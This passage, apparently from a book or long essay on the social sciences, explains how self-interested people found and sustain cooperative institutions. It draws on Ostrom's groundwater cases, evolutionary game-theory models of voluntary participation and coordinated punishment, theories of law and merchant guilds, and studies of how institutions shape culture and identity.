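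In the Raymond Basin, a city sued the other users because it believed they were not doing their share to maintain the basin. A state agency first carried out a geological study for the case and found that users were pumping more each year than the basin could safely supply. Nobody could predict how the court would divide the water. According to SuperSummary, 30 of the 32 parties then agreed to cut their pumping in proportion to what they had been taking. After a short trial, the judge imposed the same terms on the two who had refused.

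Suppose each of the 32 users had been pumping 100 units a year and the basin could supply 2,400. Each would have to cut back to 75. A user who kept taking 100 would gain 25 units while the other 31 bore most of the damage, so each would be tempted to leave the signing to the others. The court order removed that temptation. The users probably also found it easier to agree on proportional cuts because none could be confident of winning more at a full trial.

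Ostrom concluded that the users had stopped the race to pump sooner and at lower cost than if they had left the decision to the court. Users of the larger West Basin, which a 1944 report warned could be destroyed, also negotiated limits, though with more difficulty. West Basin and the neighbouring Central Basin eventually came under a joint water district.

This is good evidence that self-interested people can build an institution step by step. They first learned how much water there was, then agreed on cuts, and later set up organisations covering a wider area. No step required them to trust everyone or design a complete system. But the state supplied much of what the models assume. Its geologists provided facts that both sides could use, the lawsuit determined who had to take part, and the judge could bind those who refused.

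Self-interest can therefore explain much about who proposes rules, what the rules contain and why people revise them, but it explains less well why people obey a decision they dislike before anyone has the power to force them to. A court solved that problem for the Raymond Basin, but the founders of a first institution have no court. They must either begin with people who join willingly or find a way to join together to confront those who won't.

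## Voluntary joining and coordinated enforcement

An institution is easier to found when joining is voluntary. Farmers who doubt that a shared canal will work can keep growing rain-fed crops on their own plots, while the few who are willing start without them. It also helps if enforcers can wait to act until enough neighbours are ready to join them. In models built on these two ideas, founders sacrifice less, and their main difficulty is finding each other and starting together.

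### How staying out lets cooperators return

In *Via Freedom to Coercion* (2007), Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues modelled a population of 100 people. Five randomly chosen people at a time can join a public goods game. Anyone who stays out earns a safe 1 unit. Those who join can contribute 1 unit, and the game triples all contributions and divides them equally among those who joined. Punishers contribute and then spend 0.3 units to fine each defector 1 unit. If only one person wants to join, there is no game and that person also earns 1 unit.

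When everyone joins and contributes, each earns 2. When everyone joins and nobody contributes, each earns nothing, so people do better by staying out, which earns them 1. Others copy them until hardly anyone joins and groups become very small. In a group of five, someone who contributes 1 gets back only 0.6 from her own contribution, but in a pair she gets back 1.5, so the dilemma disappears. Two contributors who meet earn 2 each, more than the people who stay out. Others copy them, groups grow, and free riding becomes profitable again.

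Without punishers, this cycle repeats indefinitely. But small groups also make it easier to punish, as the table shows.

| Group | Each punisher earns | Each defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| One punisher and four defectors | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Two punishers and one defector | 0.7 | 0 |
| Two punishers | 2 | – |

Punishers who would fail among defectors can therefore thrive when most people stay out. Hauert and colleagues calculated how often each type would make up nearly the whole population in the long run, assuming people rarely tried a new strategy at random.

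| Rules of the game | Punishers | Contributors who don't punish | Defectors | People who stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must join | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Joining is optional, no punishers | – | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| Joining is optional, with punishers | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Punishers also fine people who stay out | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% |

A single punisher has about a 7 per cent chance of taking over a population in which everyone stays out of the joint effort, compared with 1 per cent if all types earned the same. Punishers then remain for a long time, until second-order free riders, who contribute but do not punish, replace them by chance and the cycle starts again. If punishers also fine people who stay out, a lone punisher has too many people to fine, and her chance of taking over falls to 0.5 per cent.

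When joining is compulsory, punishers could still invade a population of defectors by luck. But Boyd and Mathew (2007) point out in *A Narrow Road to Cooperation* that this can take so long that most of the time there is neither punishment nor cooperation.

Voluntary joining solves the problem only if people have a safe alternative to taking part. A household behind a flood wall cannot opt out of the flood, and Hauert and colleagues concede that nobody can opt out of preserving the climate. People who stay out may also affect those who join, for example by grazing their cattle on land that the others are trying to protect. *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (2025) extends the model to cover such effects. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* adds competition between groups. In its simulations, voluntary participation reduced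 cooperation in small groups and helped in large groups only when the income from staying out was within a limited range.

The model also assumes that only contributors punish. In 2011 David Rand and Martin Nowak let every type in the optional game punish every other type, and punishment no longer increased cooperation. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) warns more generally that results can depend on which strategies the modeller allows. The optional game therefore supports the claim that people can escape universal defection more strongly than the claim that punishers will be the ones who benefit.

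### From individual punishers to a common fund

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) adds a punishment fund to the optional game. Pool punishers pay 0.7 units into the fund before the game, and the money is then used to fine defectors and, in some versions, contributors who did not pay into the fund. The table shows the long-run share of each kind of punisher in a population of 100 people who always copy those who earn more and rarely experiment.

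| Punishers in the model | Only defectors face fines | Second-order free riders face fines too |
|---|---|---|
| Pool punishers | 14% | 100% |
| Peer punishers | 94% | 94% |
| Both kinds | 95% peer, 0.3% pool | 100% pool |

If joining is compulsory, free riders take over in the first two cases whether or not second-order free riders face fines. If joining is optional, a fund can start from nothing and last, provided it fines people who don't pay into it. Fining second-order free riders makes little difference among peer punishers, who cannot spot them unless somebody defects. When everyone pays into the fund, each person earns 1.3 units, which is more than the 1 unit they would earn by staying out but less than the 2 units peer punishers earn when they have nobody to punish.

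Sigmund and colleagues regard this as a proof of principle that self-interested people can create an institution by trial and error. The proof leaves out part of founding a real institution, because the fund fines non-payers from the beginning, as if everyone already accepted that rule. They also say that they do not specify how people set up the fund or who oversees its enforcers.

### Smaller penalties

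Optional joining also reduces the penalties an existing institution needs. Suppose an authority in the four-player game can impose penalties totaling slightly more than 12 tokens, or 3 per player, and divides them equally among the defectors. A lone defector bears the whole penalty, which is slightly more than the 12 tokens she saves by not contributing. But if all four defect, each bears only about 3 tokens, so none of them gains by switching to contributing alone. To make that switch worthwhile, the authority would need more than 12 tokens per player.

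Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues (2012), in *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*, found that a smaller penalty budget is enough to guarantee cooperation if people can stay out. The budget per player has to exceed *c*, the cost of contributing, when joining is compulsory, but only *c/n* when it is optional, where *n* is the group size. As in the previous models, this is because everyone who joins pays an entrance fee, so people leave when most participants defect, and cooperators can then start again.

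Sasaki (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation through institutional incentives and optional participation*, worked out the dynamics in full. His formulas can be used to calculate how many people must already cooperate before a given budget will work. The table shows the results for groups of five and a contribution cost of 1.

| Penalty budget per player | Share of cooperators needed at the start, compulsory joining | Share needed at the start, optional joining |
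|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 89% | None |
| 0.5 | 52% | None |
| 0.7 | 30% | None |
| Above 1 | None | None |

When joining is optional, the population may swing sharply between cooperating, defecting and staying out before it settles on cooperation. Reaching cooperation also requires that someone occasionally joins at random when nobody else does.

These results assume an existing authority, which Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues compare to Hobbes's Leviathan. The authority collects the entrance fee from everyone who joins, so second-order free riding is impossible. The models explain how a weak authority could transform a population of free riders, but Sasaki writes that the question of how such an order could emerge is "left entirely open".

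### Rewards before punishment

Rewards, by contrast, make cooperation easy to start. If an authority divides a fixed budget among cooperators, a lone cooperator receives all of it. As more people cooperate, each gets less, and full cooperation again requires a budget above *c* per player. Letting people opt out therefore adds little, because it helps cooperation start, which rewards already do. With some small budgets it even does harm, because everyone leaves a game in which some people would otherwise have cooperated.

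*Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* (Bravo and Squazzoni, 2013) reports an experiment with a different result. Punishment increased cooperation more than rewards did when people had to take part, but rewards worked better when they could leave. Bravo and Squazzoni suggest that combining rewards with a free choice led people to expect better behaviour from each other. The models leave out such expectations because people in them only copy what has already succeeded.

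An authority can also use both incentives in turn. In *How 'First Carrot, Then Stick' Incentives Promote Cooperation*, Sasaki, Chen and colleagues propose rewarding cooperators while they are rare and punishing defectors once cooperators pass a threshold, so that the budget always goes to a small number of people. By the formulas used for the table above, a group of five that switches when half the population cooperates needs about 0.52 per player, even if joining is compulsory. Either incentive alone would need 1.

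A reward fund may even work without an authority. *Rewards and the evolution of cooperation in public good games* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) presents a model in which everyone has to take part, and the group gets the full public good only if enough people contribute. *Rewarders* contribute 0.1 units to the public good and 0.1 to a reward fund. The fund grows to 2.5 times its size and goes only to people who contributed to the public good. A lone rewarder among defectors therefore gives up 0.2 and receives 0.25, so she does better than they do, and others copy her.

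People who contribute to the public good but not to the fund then do better still, and the fund disappears. In most models this second-order free riding would destroy cooperation. Here cooperation can survive without the fund, because by then so many people contribute to the public good that each is likely to be needed to reach the threshold. But if the loss from missing the threshold is too small, defectors return and the cycle begins again.

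Sasaki and Uchida point out that a punishment fund would be hard to start in the same way, because one person can hardly finance penalties for a whole group. But the founder in their model has an unusually good private investment, since her money grows by 150 per cent even when nobody joins her. The model fits a founder who can offer something valuable that only members can use, such as a mill, but not a village whose only possible reward is money collected from the villagers.

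### Choosing who may join

When anyone can join a group, free riders can too. Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014), in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, simulated groups in which people knew one another's reputations. Cooperation did not last when anyone could join, but it did when every existing member had to approve a newcomer. A group's ability to refuse members may therefore matter more for cooperation than people's ability to stay out.

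An entrance fee can also help sustain cooperation. In *Evolution of cooperation in costly institutes* (Salahshour, 2021), people choose between two public goods games, one free and one with a fee that buys nothing. Most free riders choose the free game. Once enough cooperators gather in the game with the fee, free riders find it worth paying and join them. Returns then fall, and the free riders leave again. People who pay the fee are always more likely to cooperate than those who don't. The fee helps most when the public good brings a modest return. It does harm when the return is high, because it keeps people away from a project that would have worked anyway.

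Both models assume that somebody can keep people out. Founders who control a mill or a walled pasture can do this more easily than founders who want to protect a river.

### Waiting until enough others are ready

Even when people cannot leave, enforcers can avoid acting alone. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, object that in most models, punishers act automatically, however few of them there are. Ethnographers report that people usually gossip first, find out whether others agree, and then punish together.

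In their model, groups of 18 people stay together for 25 rounds on average. Before the first round, each punisher signals that she is willing to punish. If enough others signal too, the punishers cooperate and punish anyone who defects. If too few signal, the punishers defect and punish nobody. Non-punishers start by defecting but cooperate in later rounds if the group has punished defectors.

Punishing also becomes easier when more people do it. If the contribution to the public good is 1 unit, a lone punisher loses 1.5 units for each defector she punishes. With two punishers, each loses about 0.38 units per defector. With four, each loses about 0.09, so together they lose only a quarter of what one would lose alone. A punisher who signals and finds herself alone loses the 1.5 units she used on the signal. If she had punished all 17 others by herself, she would have lost another 25.5.

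The signal has to use up resources, because otherwise people could pretend to be willing to punish and leave the punishing to others. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles set the amount high enough that people who pretend do not gain.

### The decisive enforcer

A punisher in this model gains only when her group has exactly as many punishers as it needs. If there are fewer, her signal is wasted, and if there are more, the group would have punished defectors without her. She is in the same position as the decisive payer in the four-player game, who benefits from supporting the fine only if exactly two others do.

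The four-player fund can show what follows in a large population. Suppose people form random groups of four, and a share *p* of the population is willing to pay. Paying always uses up 4 tokens, and it brings a player 12 more when exactly two of the other three pay. It is therefore worthwhile if the chance of that is above one-third, or

3*p*²(1 − *p*) > 1/3

This holds when *p* is between about 45 and 84 per cent. Below 45 per cent, payers earn less than non-payers and die out. Above that, they spread until they reach 84 per cent, where the two types do equally well. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles found the same pattern with most thresholds. Punishers and non-punishers coexist in the long run, but only if there are enough punishers at the start.

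This mixture survives second-order free riding. If people appear who cooperate whenever they see enough signals but never punish, they replace the non-punishers, and the share of punishers stays about the same. If more punishers gave up, more groups would fall below the threshold, and the remaining punishers would gain more from punishing.

### Can punishers spread when they are rare?

Rare punishers cannot spread if groups form at random. A rare punisher almost never meets another, so signalling lowers her payoff and brings her no benefit. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles therefore assumed a relatedness of 0.07 within groups, a rough estimate for foraging groups and a little over half that of first cousins. A rare punisher in a group of 18 then has about 1.2 other punishers with her on average. If her companions' types were independent of one another, she would have at least three other punishers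 with her about 11 per cent of the time.

Punishers who need one, two or three others to join them can spread even when they are very rare if each contribution produces benefits worth four times its cost, but not if the benefits are worth only twice the cost. In the successful cases, punishment takes at most four punishers in a group of 18. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles calculate that such groups can achieve about two-thirds of the highest gains from cooperation. Punishers who need more partners could achieve more, but they cannot spread in a population where punishers who need fewer are already common.

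The result also holds in groups of 72 and with lower relatedness if the benefits of cooperation are somewhat larger. The key condition is assortment, which need not come from kinship. People who recognise fellow enforcers by reputation, or who expect support because they share an identity, could get the same start.

Coordinated punishment is one of the better answers to the founding problem, because it starts with few punishers and no authority. But it still depends on who can strike back, an objection that *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) makes in its title. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles had already argued that a badly outnumbered target is unlikely to do much harm. This is plausible for a thief acting alone, but less so for one whose brothers might defend him.

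### Law as a shared signal

Unlike real neighbours, the punishers in this model never disagree about who deserves punishment. If a merchant delivers grain that got wet in a storm, for example, one customer may call it cheating and another bad luck.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast built a theory of law on this difficulty in their 2012 article *What Is Law?* In their model, a seller deals with two buyers, who can punish him only by refusing to trade. He can survive a boycott by one of them but not by both. Suppose joining a boycott costs a buyer 3 tokens. If both join, the seller behaves, which is worth 10 tokens to each buyer. The table shows one buyer's gain or loss.

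| | The other buyer boycotts | The other buyer keeps trading |
|---|---|---|
| She boycotts | +7 | −3 |
| She keeps trading | 0 | 0 |

The two buyers are in an Assurance game. Each should join if she thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance that the other will. But if each relies on her own idea of what counts as cheating, neither can predict when the other will act, and the seller can exploit the cases on which they disagree.

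Hadfield and Weingast propose that law solves this problem by publicly classifying conduct as wrongful or not. The buyers boycott when an act is wrongful under the law, because each expects the other to do so. They don't need police, and neither has to agree with every verdict, as long as the law protects each of them often enough to be worth supporting. Hadfield and Weingast argue that this explains why legal rules tend to be public, clear, stable and general, since people cannot coordinate on rules they don't know or that change without warning.

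Medieval Iceland had courts but no executive. An official called the lawspeaker recited the laws at the assembly, but a man who won his case had to enforce the verdict himself with the help of his allies. Because the verdict was public, those allies and everyone else knew which side to join.

In this theory, a founder needs much less power than Hobbes thought. She has to offer a classification that people find acceptable and make sure everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. But two rival judges would bring back the original confusion, so people still have to settle on one.

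### Merchant guilds

Medieval merchants had a similar problem with rulers. A ruler wanted foreign merchants to keep coming because he taxed their trade, but he could also seize their goods or leave them unprotected. Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast argued in a 1994 article that merchant guilds arose partly to make rulers' promises of protection credible.

Suppose a ruler collects 1 silver mark a year from each of 100 merchants and could seize goods worth 20 marks from one of them. If only the victim stays away afterwards, the ruler takes 20 years to lose as much as he gained. If all 100 stay away, he loses that much in less than three months. The merchants therefore need to hear about the seizure, agree that it was wrongful, and leave together.

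Merchants also need to stay away during an embargo. Foreign goods become scarce and prices rise, so any merchant who breaks the embargo can make a large profit, and the ruler can offer him special privileges. The problem is then once again temptation rather than coordination. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast concluded that merchants needed an organisation that could punish its own members as well as spread news.

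When the German Hansa, a league of trading towns, declared an embargo against Flanders in 1358, it threatened to expel any town or merchant that broke it. Bruges tried to win over individual towns by offering them privileges, but Cologne refused, and the Flemish gave in in 1360.

This is strong evidence that a group without an army can discipline a ruler. It is weaker evidence about how institutions begin, because the Hansa's members were towns that already had governments, courts and taxes. The economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie has objected that merchant guilds lasted mainly because they let members exclude competitors and shared the profits with rulers. Both accounts may describe the same guild, since an organisation strong enough to enforce an embargo could also enforce a monopoly.

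### Does the circle dissolve?

Some philosophers think the circular problem rests on a mistake about what institutions are. The economist and philosopher Ken Binmore answers the question of who guards the guardians by arguing that they guard each other. A policeman who takes bribes has to fear a judge, a corrupt judge has to fear the voters or other officials, and all of them rely on the police. If everyone's behaviour is the best reply to everyone else's, this arrangement needs no outside enforcer, and so no endless chain of guardians.

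Francesco Guala and Frank Hindriks developed a related view, in which institutions are rules that describe an equilibrium. In one of their examples, two tribes avoid fights by grazing their herds on opposite sides of a river. Neither needs a border guard, since a tribe that expects the other to defend its land does best to stay off it. If the river dries up, the dry bed can still serve as the border as long as both tribes treat it as one.

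The argument resolves the regress of enforcers that troubled Elster. It also shows that cooperating and supporting an institution need not differ in kind, since both can be parts of one equilibrium. But a loop of officials who all take bribes can be just as stable, because a policeman gains little by refusing a bribe if the judge will sell the verdict anyway.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms clarified the remaining problem by using the *stag hunt*, a game based on a story by Rousseau, to study the social contract. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, or each can catch a hare alone. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3, and someone who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. A hunter should go after the stag only if she is more than 75 per cent sure that the other will. Two hunters who have always caught hares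 have no reason to be that sure, even though both know they would be better off with the stag.

Skyrms explored several ways a population could move from hunting hare to hunting stag. Hunters who interact mainly with neighbours and copy the most successful can spread stag hunting from a small cluster. Hunters who can choose their partners soon find others like themselves. Signals help even if they have no meaning at first, because a few stag hunters can come to recognise each other by a signal that nobody else uses. In a stag hunt, unlike a Prisoner's Dilemma, a hare hunter gains nothing by sending that signal to lure someone else into hunting stag.

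Although stag hunting is an equilibrium, each of these routes to it also needs some feature of the situation, such as neighbours, a choice of partners or a signal, that gives people reason to expect the same thing at the same time.

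## How institutions change identity and willingness to cooperate

An institution that has worked for years can also make people more willing to cooperate. Farmers who have always seen water thieves pay a fine expect their neighbours to keep to the rota. In time they may come to see stealing water as shameful, or everyone along the canal as one community. Institutions can therefore help create the willingness to cooperate that they depend on.

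### A town with a tipping point

Suppose each household in a town saves 12 tokens a year by not contributing to a common fund, and the fine for getting caught is 24 tokens. The households that contribute also pay for watchmen and report offenders, so the chance of getting caught equals the share of households that contributed the year before. If 70 per cent contributed, a free rider can expect to pay 16.8 tokens in fines.

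One household in ten always contributes and one in ten never does. The others compare the expected fine with the 12 tokens, but some feel a little guilty about free riding and others resent contributing, so they start to contribute at different expected fines. These are spread evenly between 9.6 and 14.4 tokens, which corresponds to a 40 to 60 per cent chance of getting caught. The table shows the share of contributors in two towns that start almost the same.

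| At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 58% | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| 48% | 42% | 18% | 10% | 10% |

The town has two stable states, at 10 and 90 per cent, and a tipping point at 50 per cent. An outside government could start the climb from 10 to 90 per cent by catching slightly more than half of the free riders for one year, and could then leave. If it caught only 40 per cent of them, even twenty years of enforcement would not start the climb.

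A short lapse can do lasting damage in the same way. If the council of a town where 90 per cent of people contribute cuts the fine to 13 tokens for one year, the share of contributors falls to 45 per cent. Restoring the old fine does not bring back the lost contributors, because the town is now below the tipping point. Economists call an effect that outlasts its cause *hysteresis*.

Courts can protect cooperation against some shocks, even if they seem unnecessary in good years. Buchen's *Institutional resilience* models traders who keep dealing with each other as long as neither cheats. Suppose an honest deal brings each trader 1 token, while cheating brings the cheat 2 and loses the victim 1. If each deal has an even chance of leading to another, honesty is just worthwhile without a court. If a recession lowers that chance to 30 per cent, honesty remains worthwhile only if courts make cheats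 pay full damages at least 29 per cent of the time.

### When enforcement and goodwill replace each other

The feedback can also run the other way, with more cooperation leading to weaker enforcement. Suppose a second town hires watchmen only when it needs them, so the chance of getting caught equals the share of households that did not contribute. If all households reacted at once, the share contributing would swing between 10 and 90 per cent from year to year. If only a tenth of households reconsider each year, the share settles at 50 per cent.

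This town has no tipping point, but it is hard to improve. If an outside government adds enough watchmen to catch another 10 per cent of free riders, the share of contributors rises to only 58 per cent. As people behave better, the town cuts back its own watch, so the chance of getting caught is 52 per cent instead of 60.

Bisin and Verdier (2024), in *On the Joint Evolution of Culture and Political Institutions*, call culture and institutions *complements* when they reinforce each other, as in the first town, and *substitutes* when they offset each other, as in the second. Their *cultural multiplier* is the total change in an institution divided by the change that would have occurred if people's values had stayed the same, minus one. It is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. In the second town, the chance of getting caught rose by 2 percentage points instead of 10, so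 the multiplier is 2/10 − 1 = −0.8.

In one of Bisin and Verdier's examples, the elite consists of aristocrats, who live off taxes on workers, and a bourgeoisie, who also work. A mostly bourgeois elite gains by giving workers some control over taxes, because workers who expect low taxes work harder. This also gives aristocrats less reason to bring up their children as aristocrats, so the bourgeoisie grows and hands over more power to workers. If aristocrats dominate at the start, the process may never begin. The same push towards democracy can therefore transform one country and have no lasting effect on another. *Culture, Institutions & the Long Divergence* (Bisin, Rubin and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to explain how Western Europe moved towards secular states and the Middle East towards theocratic ones.

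In the second example, some workers have a civic culture that leads them to watch for corruption among officials. Parents are keener to pass this culture on when workers have more political power. But when more citizens watch officials voluntarily, society has less need to give workers formal power to restrain those officials. A reform that gives workers more power can therefore partly undo itself.

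These examples show that both kinds of feedback are possible, but not how strong they are in real societies. Bisin and Verdier know of no study that has estimated the size of a cultural multiplier, although several provide evidence on whether it is positive or negative.

### What parents teach

If people learn their values from their parents, the feedback can take generations. *The Scope of Cooperation* (Tabellini, 2008) models people who meet at random and play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Everyone gets some satisfaction from cooperating, but less with socially distant people. This satisfaction fades quickly with distance for people with *limited morality*, who are honest mainly with relatives and friends, and slowly for people with *generalised morality*, who therefore also cooperate with many strangers. Parents judge their children's lives by their own values, so only those with generalised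 morality make an effort to teach it.

In Tabellini's model, each generation votes on how strictly the courts should enforce agreements between strangers. People with generalised morality want strict courts, because strangers sometimes cheat them. Under the model's assumptions, people with limited morality want lax courts, because they do the cheating. Parents put more effort into teaching good values when they expect strict courts, because their children can then cooperate safely with more people, and so those values make more difference to how they live.

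Suppose a fifth of children acquire generalised morality whatever their parents do. Teaching it raises a child's chance of acquiring it by 70 percentage points if the parent expects strict courts and by 50 if the parent expects lax ones. Under strict courts, the share of people with generalised morality settles at 67 per cent, and this majority keeps the courts strict. Under lax courts, it settles at 40 per cent, and the other 60 per cent keep the courts lax.

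If fewer than about 43 per cent of parents initially have generalised morality, the society always ends up with lax courts, and if more than 60 per cent do, it always ends up with strict ones. Between these levels, the outcome depends on which kind of court parents expect. For example, if half of all parents have generalised morality and expect strict courts, 55 per cent of the next generation acquire it and vote for strict courts. If the same parents expect lax courts, only 45 per cent of the next generation acquire it, and lax courts win the vote.

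This could explain why voters keep weak institutions even when better ones are available. But the result depends on people voting for whatever suits them personally. Cheats might also vote for strict courts if they expected others to cheat them, or if stricter courts made honest people much more willing to deal with them.

In this model, better enforcement can weaken values. If a local boss punishes anyone who cheats a neighbour, even people with limited morality treat their neighbours well. Parents then have less to gain by teaching better values, and generalised morality declines. Tabellini applies this to southern Italy, where the state remained weak after feudalism ended, and the mafia and local patrons protected their own clients. This is another possible reason for the regional differences Putnam found. If enforcement improves equally for neighbours and strangers, values can improve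 or worsen.

### Too little enforcement now, too much later

People who choose institutions to suit the present population may also end up with more enforcement than they need. *On the Coevolution of Cooperation and Social Institutions* (Salazar and Szentes, 2021) models a society with two types of people: cooperators, who always cooperate, and strategic people, who try to find out when nobody is watching and cheat when they can. The society gradually adjusts its *institutional capital*, the share of encounters in which it can force people to cooperate, towards the level that would be best if the mix of types stayed the same.

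Suppose two people who cooperate each gain 1 unit, and two who defect gain nothing. Someone who cheats a cooperator gains 1.3, and the cooperator loses 5. Strategic people give up 0.2 to find out when they can cheat. Suppose also that each person's share of the institution's running costs is half the square of the proportion of encounters it covers. The table compares the state this society can settle into with the best state it could maintain in the long run.

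| | Resting point | Long-run optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters in which the institution enforces cooperation | 81% | 33% |
| Strategic people | 17% | 0% |
| Average payoff | 0.48 | 0.94 |

As in Powers's "tragedy of the political game", people cut back enforcement when nobody is cheating, so the society does not stay at the optimum. Strategic people then spread, and the society has to build a much larger institution to contain them. Salazar and Szentes prove that every resting point in their model has more institutional capital than the long-run optimum. If there are several resting points, those with more institutional capital also have more strategic people and lower average payoffs.

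Before a society with a large police force could disband half of it, it would have to strengthen enforcement until people no longer gained by cheating, and then wait until cheats had disappeared. The optimum, enforcement in exactly a third of encounters, also leaves no margin for safety, because strategic people do better than cooperators as soon as there are any of them. To withstand a sudden influx of 5 per cent strategic people, the society in the example would have to enforce cooperation in about 63 per cent of encounters. Some enforcement that looks excessive may therefore be a sensible precaution.

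### Institutions that undermine themselves

An institution can weaken its own support long before anyone's behaviour changes. Greif and Laitin, in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, use the term *quasi-parameters* for conditions that people take as fixed but that an institution slowly alters, such as wealth, knowledge or identity. An institution is *self-reinforcing* if these changes widen the range of circumstances in which people would keep following its rules, and *self-undermining* if they narrow it. Meanwhile, people usually carry on as before because they rely on familiar rules to predict what others will do, pay little attention to small changes, and find it hard to agree on a new arrangement.

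The first town can illustrate a self-undermining institution. Suppose living under the watchmen gradually reduces people's guilt about free riding, so that the expected fine needed to make each undecided household contribute rises by 1 token a year. For seven years, 90 per cent of households continue to contribute. The share then falls to 77 per cent in the eighth year and 10 per cent in the ninth, so someone who looked only at behaviour would have had one year's warning.

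Greif and Laitin compare medieval Genoa and Venice. In both cities, strong clans agreed to govern together to profit from trade, and at first both arrangements worked. Political order lasted in Venice, where people's attachment to their clans seems to have weakened slowly, but it often broke down in Genoa, where clans became more important. Greif has argued elsewhere that peace in Genoa depended on the clans' ability to deter one another, which gave each clan a reason to arm itself and recruit supporters. An institution that made peace between clans could therefore strengthen the clan loyalties that threatened that peace.

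Enforcement that adjusts to the current level of cheating can also produce cycles. *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (Ke, Yu and colleagues, 2025) models punishment that becomes harsher when defectors are common and milder when cooperators are. The punishment takes away what defectors gain from cooperators, and part of it can go towards compensating the victims.

In one example, a defector gains 2 from a cooperator, who loses 0.6, and punishment eases once more than half the population cooperates. The outcome depends on the fraction of the defector's original gain that a victim receives as compensation under full punishment.

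| Compensation under full punishment | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Everyone can remain a defector despite full punishment |
| 0.4 | Cooperation and punishment rise and fall in turn |
| 0.8 | Half the population cooperates under moderate punishment |

With compensation of 0.2, a lone cooperator gets back only 0.4 of the 0.6 she loses, so she still does worse than the defectors. Harsh punishment cannot start cooperation in this case, because it only removes what defectors gain by exploiting cooperators, and there are none to exploit. Even the best outcome in the table is modest, partly because punishment eases too early. By the model's formulas, if punishment eased only when more than 80 per cent cooperated, the population in the last row would settle at 80 per cent.

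Ke and colleagues do not explain who administers the punishment or why the punishers adjust it this way. Their model shows that a responsive institution can be unstable, but it is not evidence that this mechanism caused any real cycle of crime and punishment.

### Building a nation

Institutions can also change whom people regard as members of their group. *Tribe or Nation?* (Miguel 2004) compares two nearby rural districts, Busia in Kenya and Meatu in Tanzania. The districts had similar geography and ethnic diversity, and colonial powers had drawn the border between the two countries. After independence, the Kenyan and Tanzanian governments adopted different policies.

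Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, promoted Swahili as a common language, had schools teach a national identity, and abolished the office of tribal chief. Kenya's leaders did much less to build a national identity and often favoured their own ethnic groups, as Moi did with the coffee board's money.

Miguel looked at how well communities funded their primary schools, which depended partly on local contributions. In the Kenyan district, communities with average ethnic diversity had about 25 per cent less local school funding than communities with a single ethnic group. In the Tanzanian district, the difference was close to zero.

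This suggests that a state can create a shared identity that helps people cooperate. But comparing two districts cannot separate the effect of nation-building from other differences between the countries. Tanzania also reorganised village government and moved many people into new villages, sometimes by force. Better local government could have helped diverse communities raise money even if their members' loyalties had not changed.

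A resettlement programme in Indonesia provides stronger causal evidence. In the 1980s the government moved about two million people from the crowded inner islands to hundreds of new villages. Planners often placed migrants with little regard for ethnicity, so some villages became much more mixed than others largely by accident. *Unity in Diversity?* (Bazzi et al., 2019) studied the results decades later.

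In villages with many small ethnic groups, people more often spoke the national language at home, married across ethnic lines and gave their children names that were not specific to one group. In villages with a few large groups, ethnic attachments grew stronger. The villages with many small groups also had more trust, more public goods and less ethnic conflict than those with a few large ones.

The Indonesian state created the setting, but everyday contact seems to explain much of the change in identity. Someone in a village of ten small groups needs a common language to trade or find a spouse, while someone in a village of two large groups can do both within her own group. A new institution can therefore build a wider identity or strengthen an old one, depending on whom it brings together.

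Governments can also strengthen narrow identities by directing benefits to particular ethnic groups. Tabellini points out that African governments often do this, and cites evidence that ethnic identity is stronger among people more exposed to public policies. If belonging to an ethnic group helps a farmer get a road or a clinic, she has a reason to stress that identity. The existing ethnic associations that Bates thought farmers could use to press their demands may therefore owe some of their strength to earlier governments.

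### Habits that outlast enforcement

Experiments can show whether cooperation under one set of rules continues after those rules no longer apply. In *Habits of Virtue*, Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand (2016) first had people play a series of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. For some players, the games usually lasted long enough to make cooperation worthwhile. For others, they usually ended almost immediately. Everyone then played several one-off games with strangers, in which acting selfishly earned them more.

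Players who had played the longer games first were more generous and trusting in the one-off games, and more willing to punish selfish behaviour. The effect appeared only among people who tended to rely on intuition. Peysakhovich and Rand concluded that people develop habits that work well in their usual surroundings and apply them elsewhere without much thought.

Reciprocity made cooperation worthwhile in the longer games, so this experiment did not test a formal institution. Michael Stagnaro, Antonio Arechar and Rand (2017) tested one in *From Good Institutions to Generous Citizens*. Several hundred participants played a public goods game in which a central institution punished low contributors, much more effectively in some groups than in others. Afterwards, each participant could give money to a stranger who had no way to respond.

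Experiencing effective punishment led participants to give more, but it did not make them significantly more willing to give up money to punish someone who had treated a third person selfishly. First-order cooperation may therefore not automatically lead to the second-order cooperation, such as enforcing norms, that institutions need to sustain themselves.

The two experiments differ on this point, perhaps because players in the long repeated games had to respond to cheats themselves, while those under central punishment could leave that to the institution. If so, villagers who take turns guarding the canal may become more willing to enforce the rules than villagers who hire a guard. Neither experiment shows how long such habits last, because participants played the later games soon after the earlier ones.

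### Honesty in 23 societies

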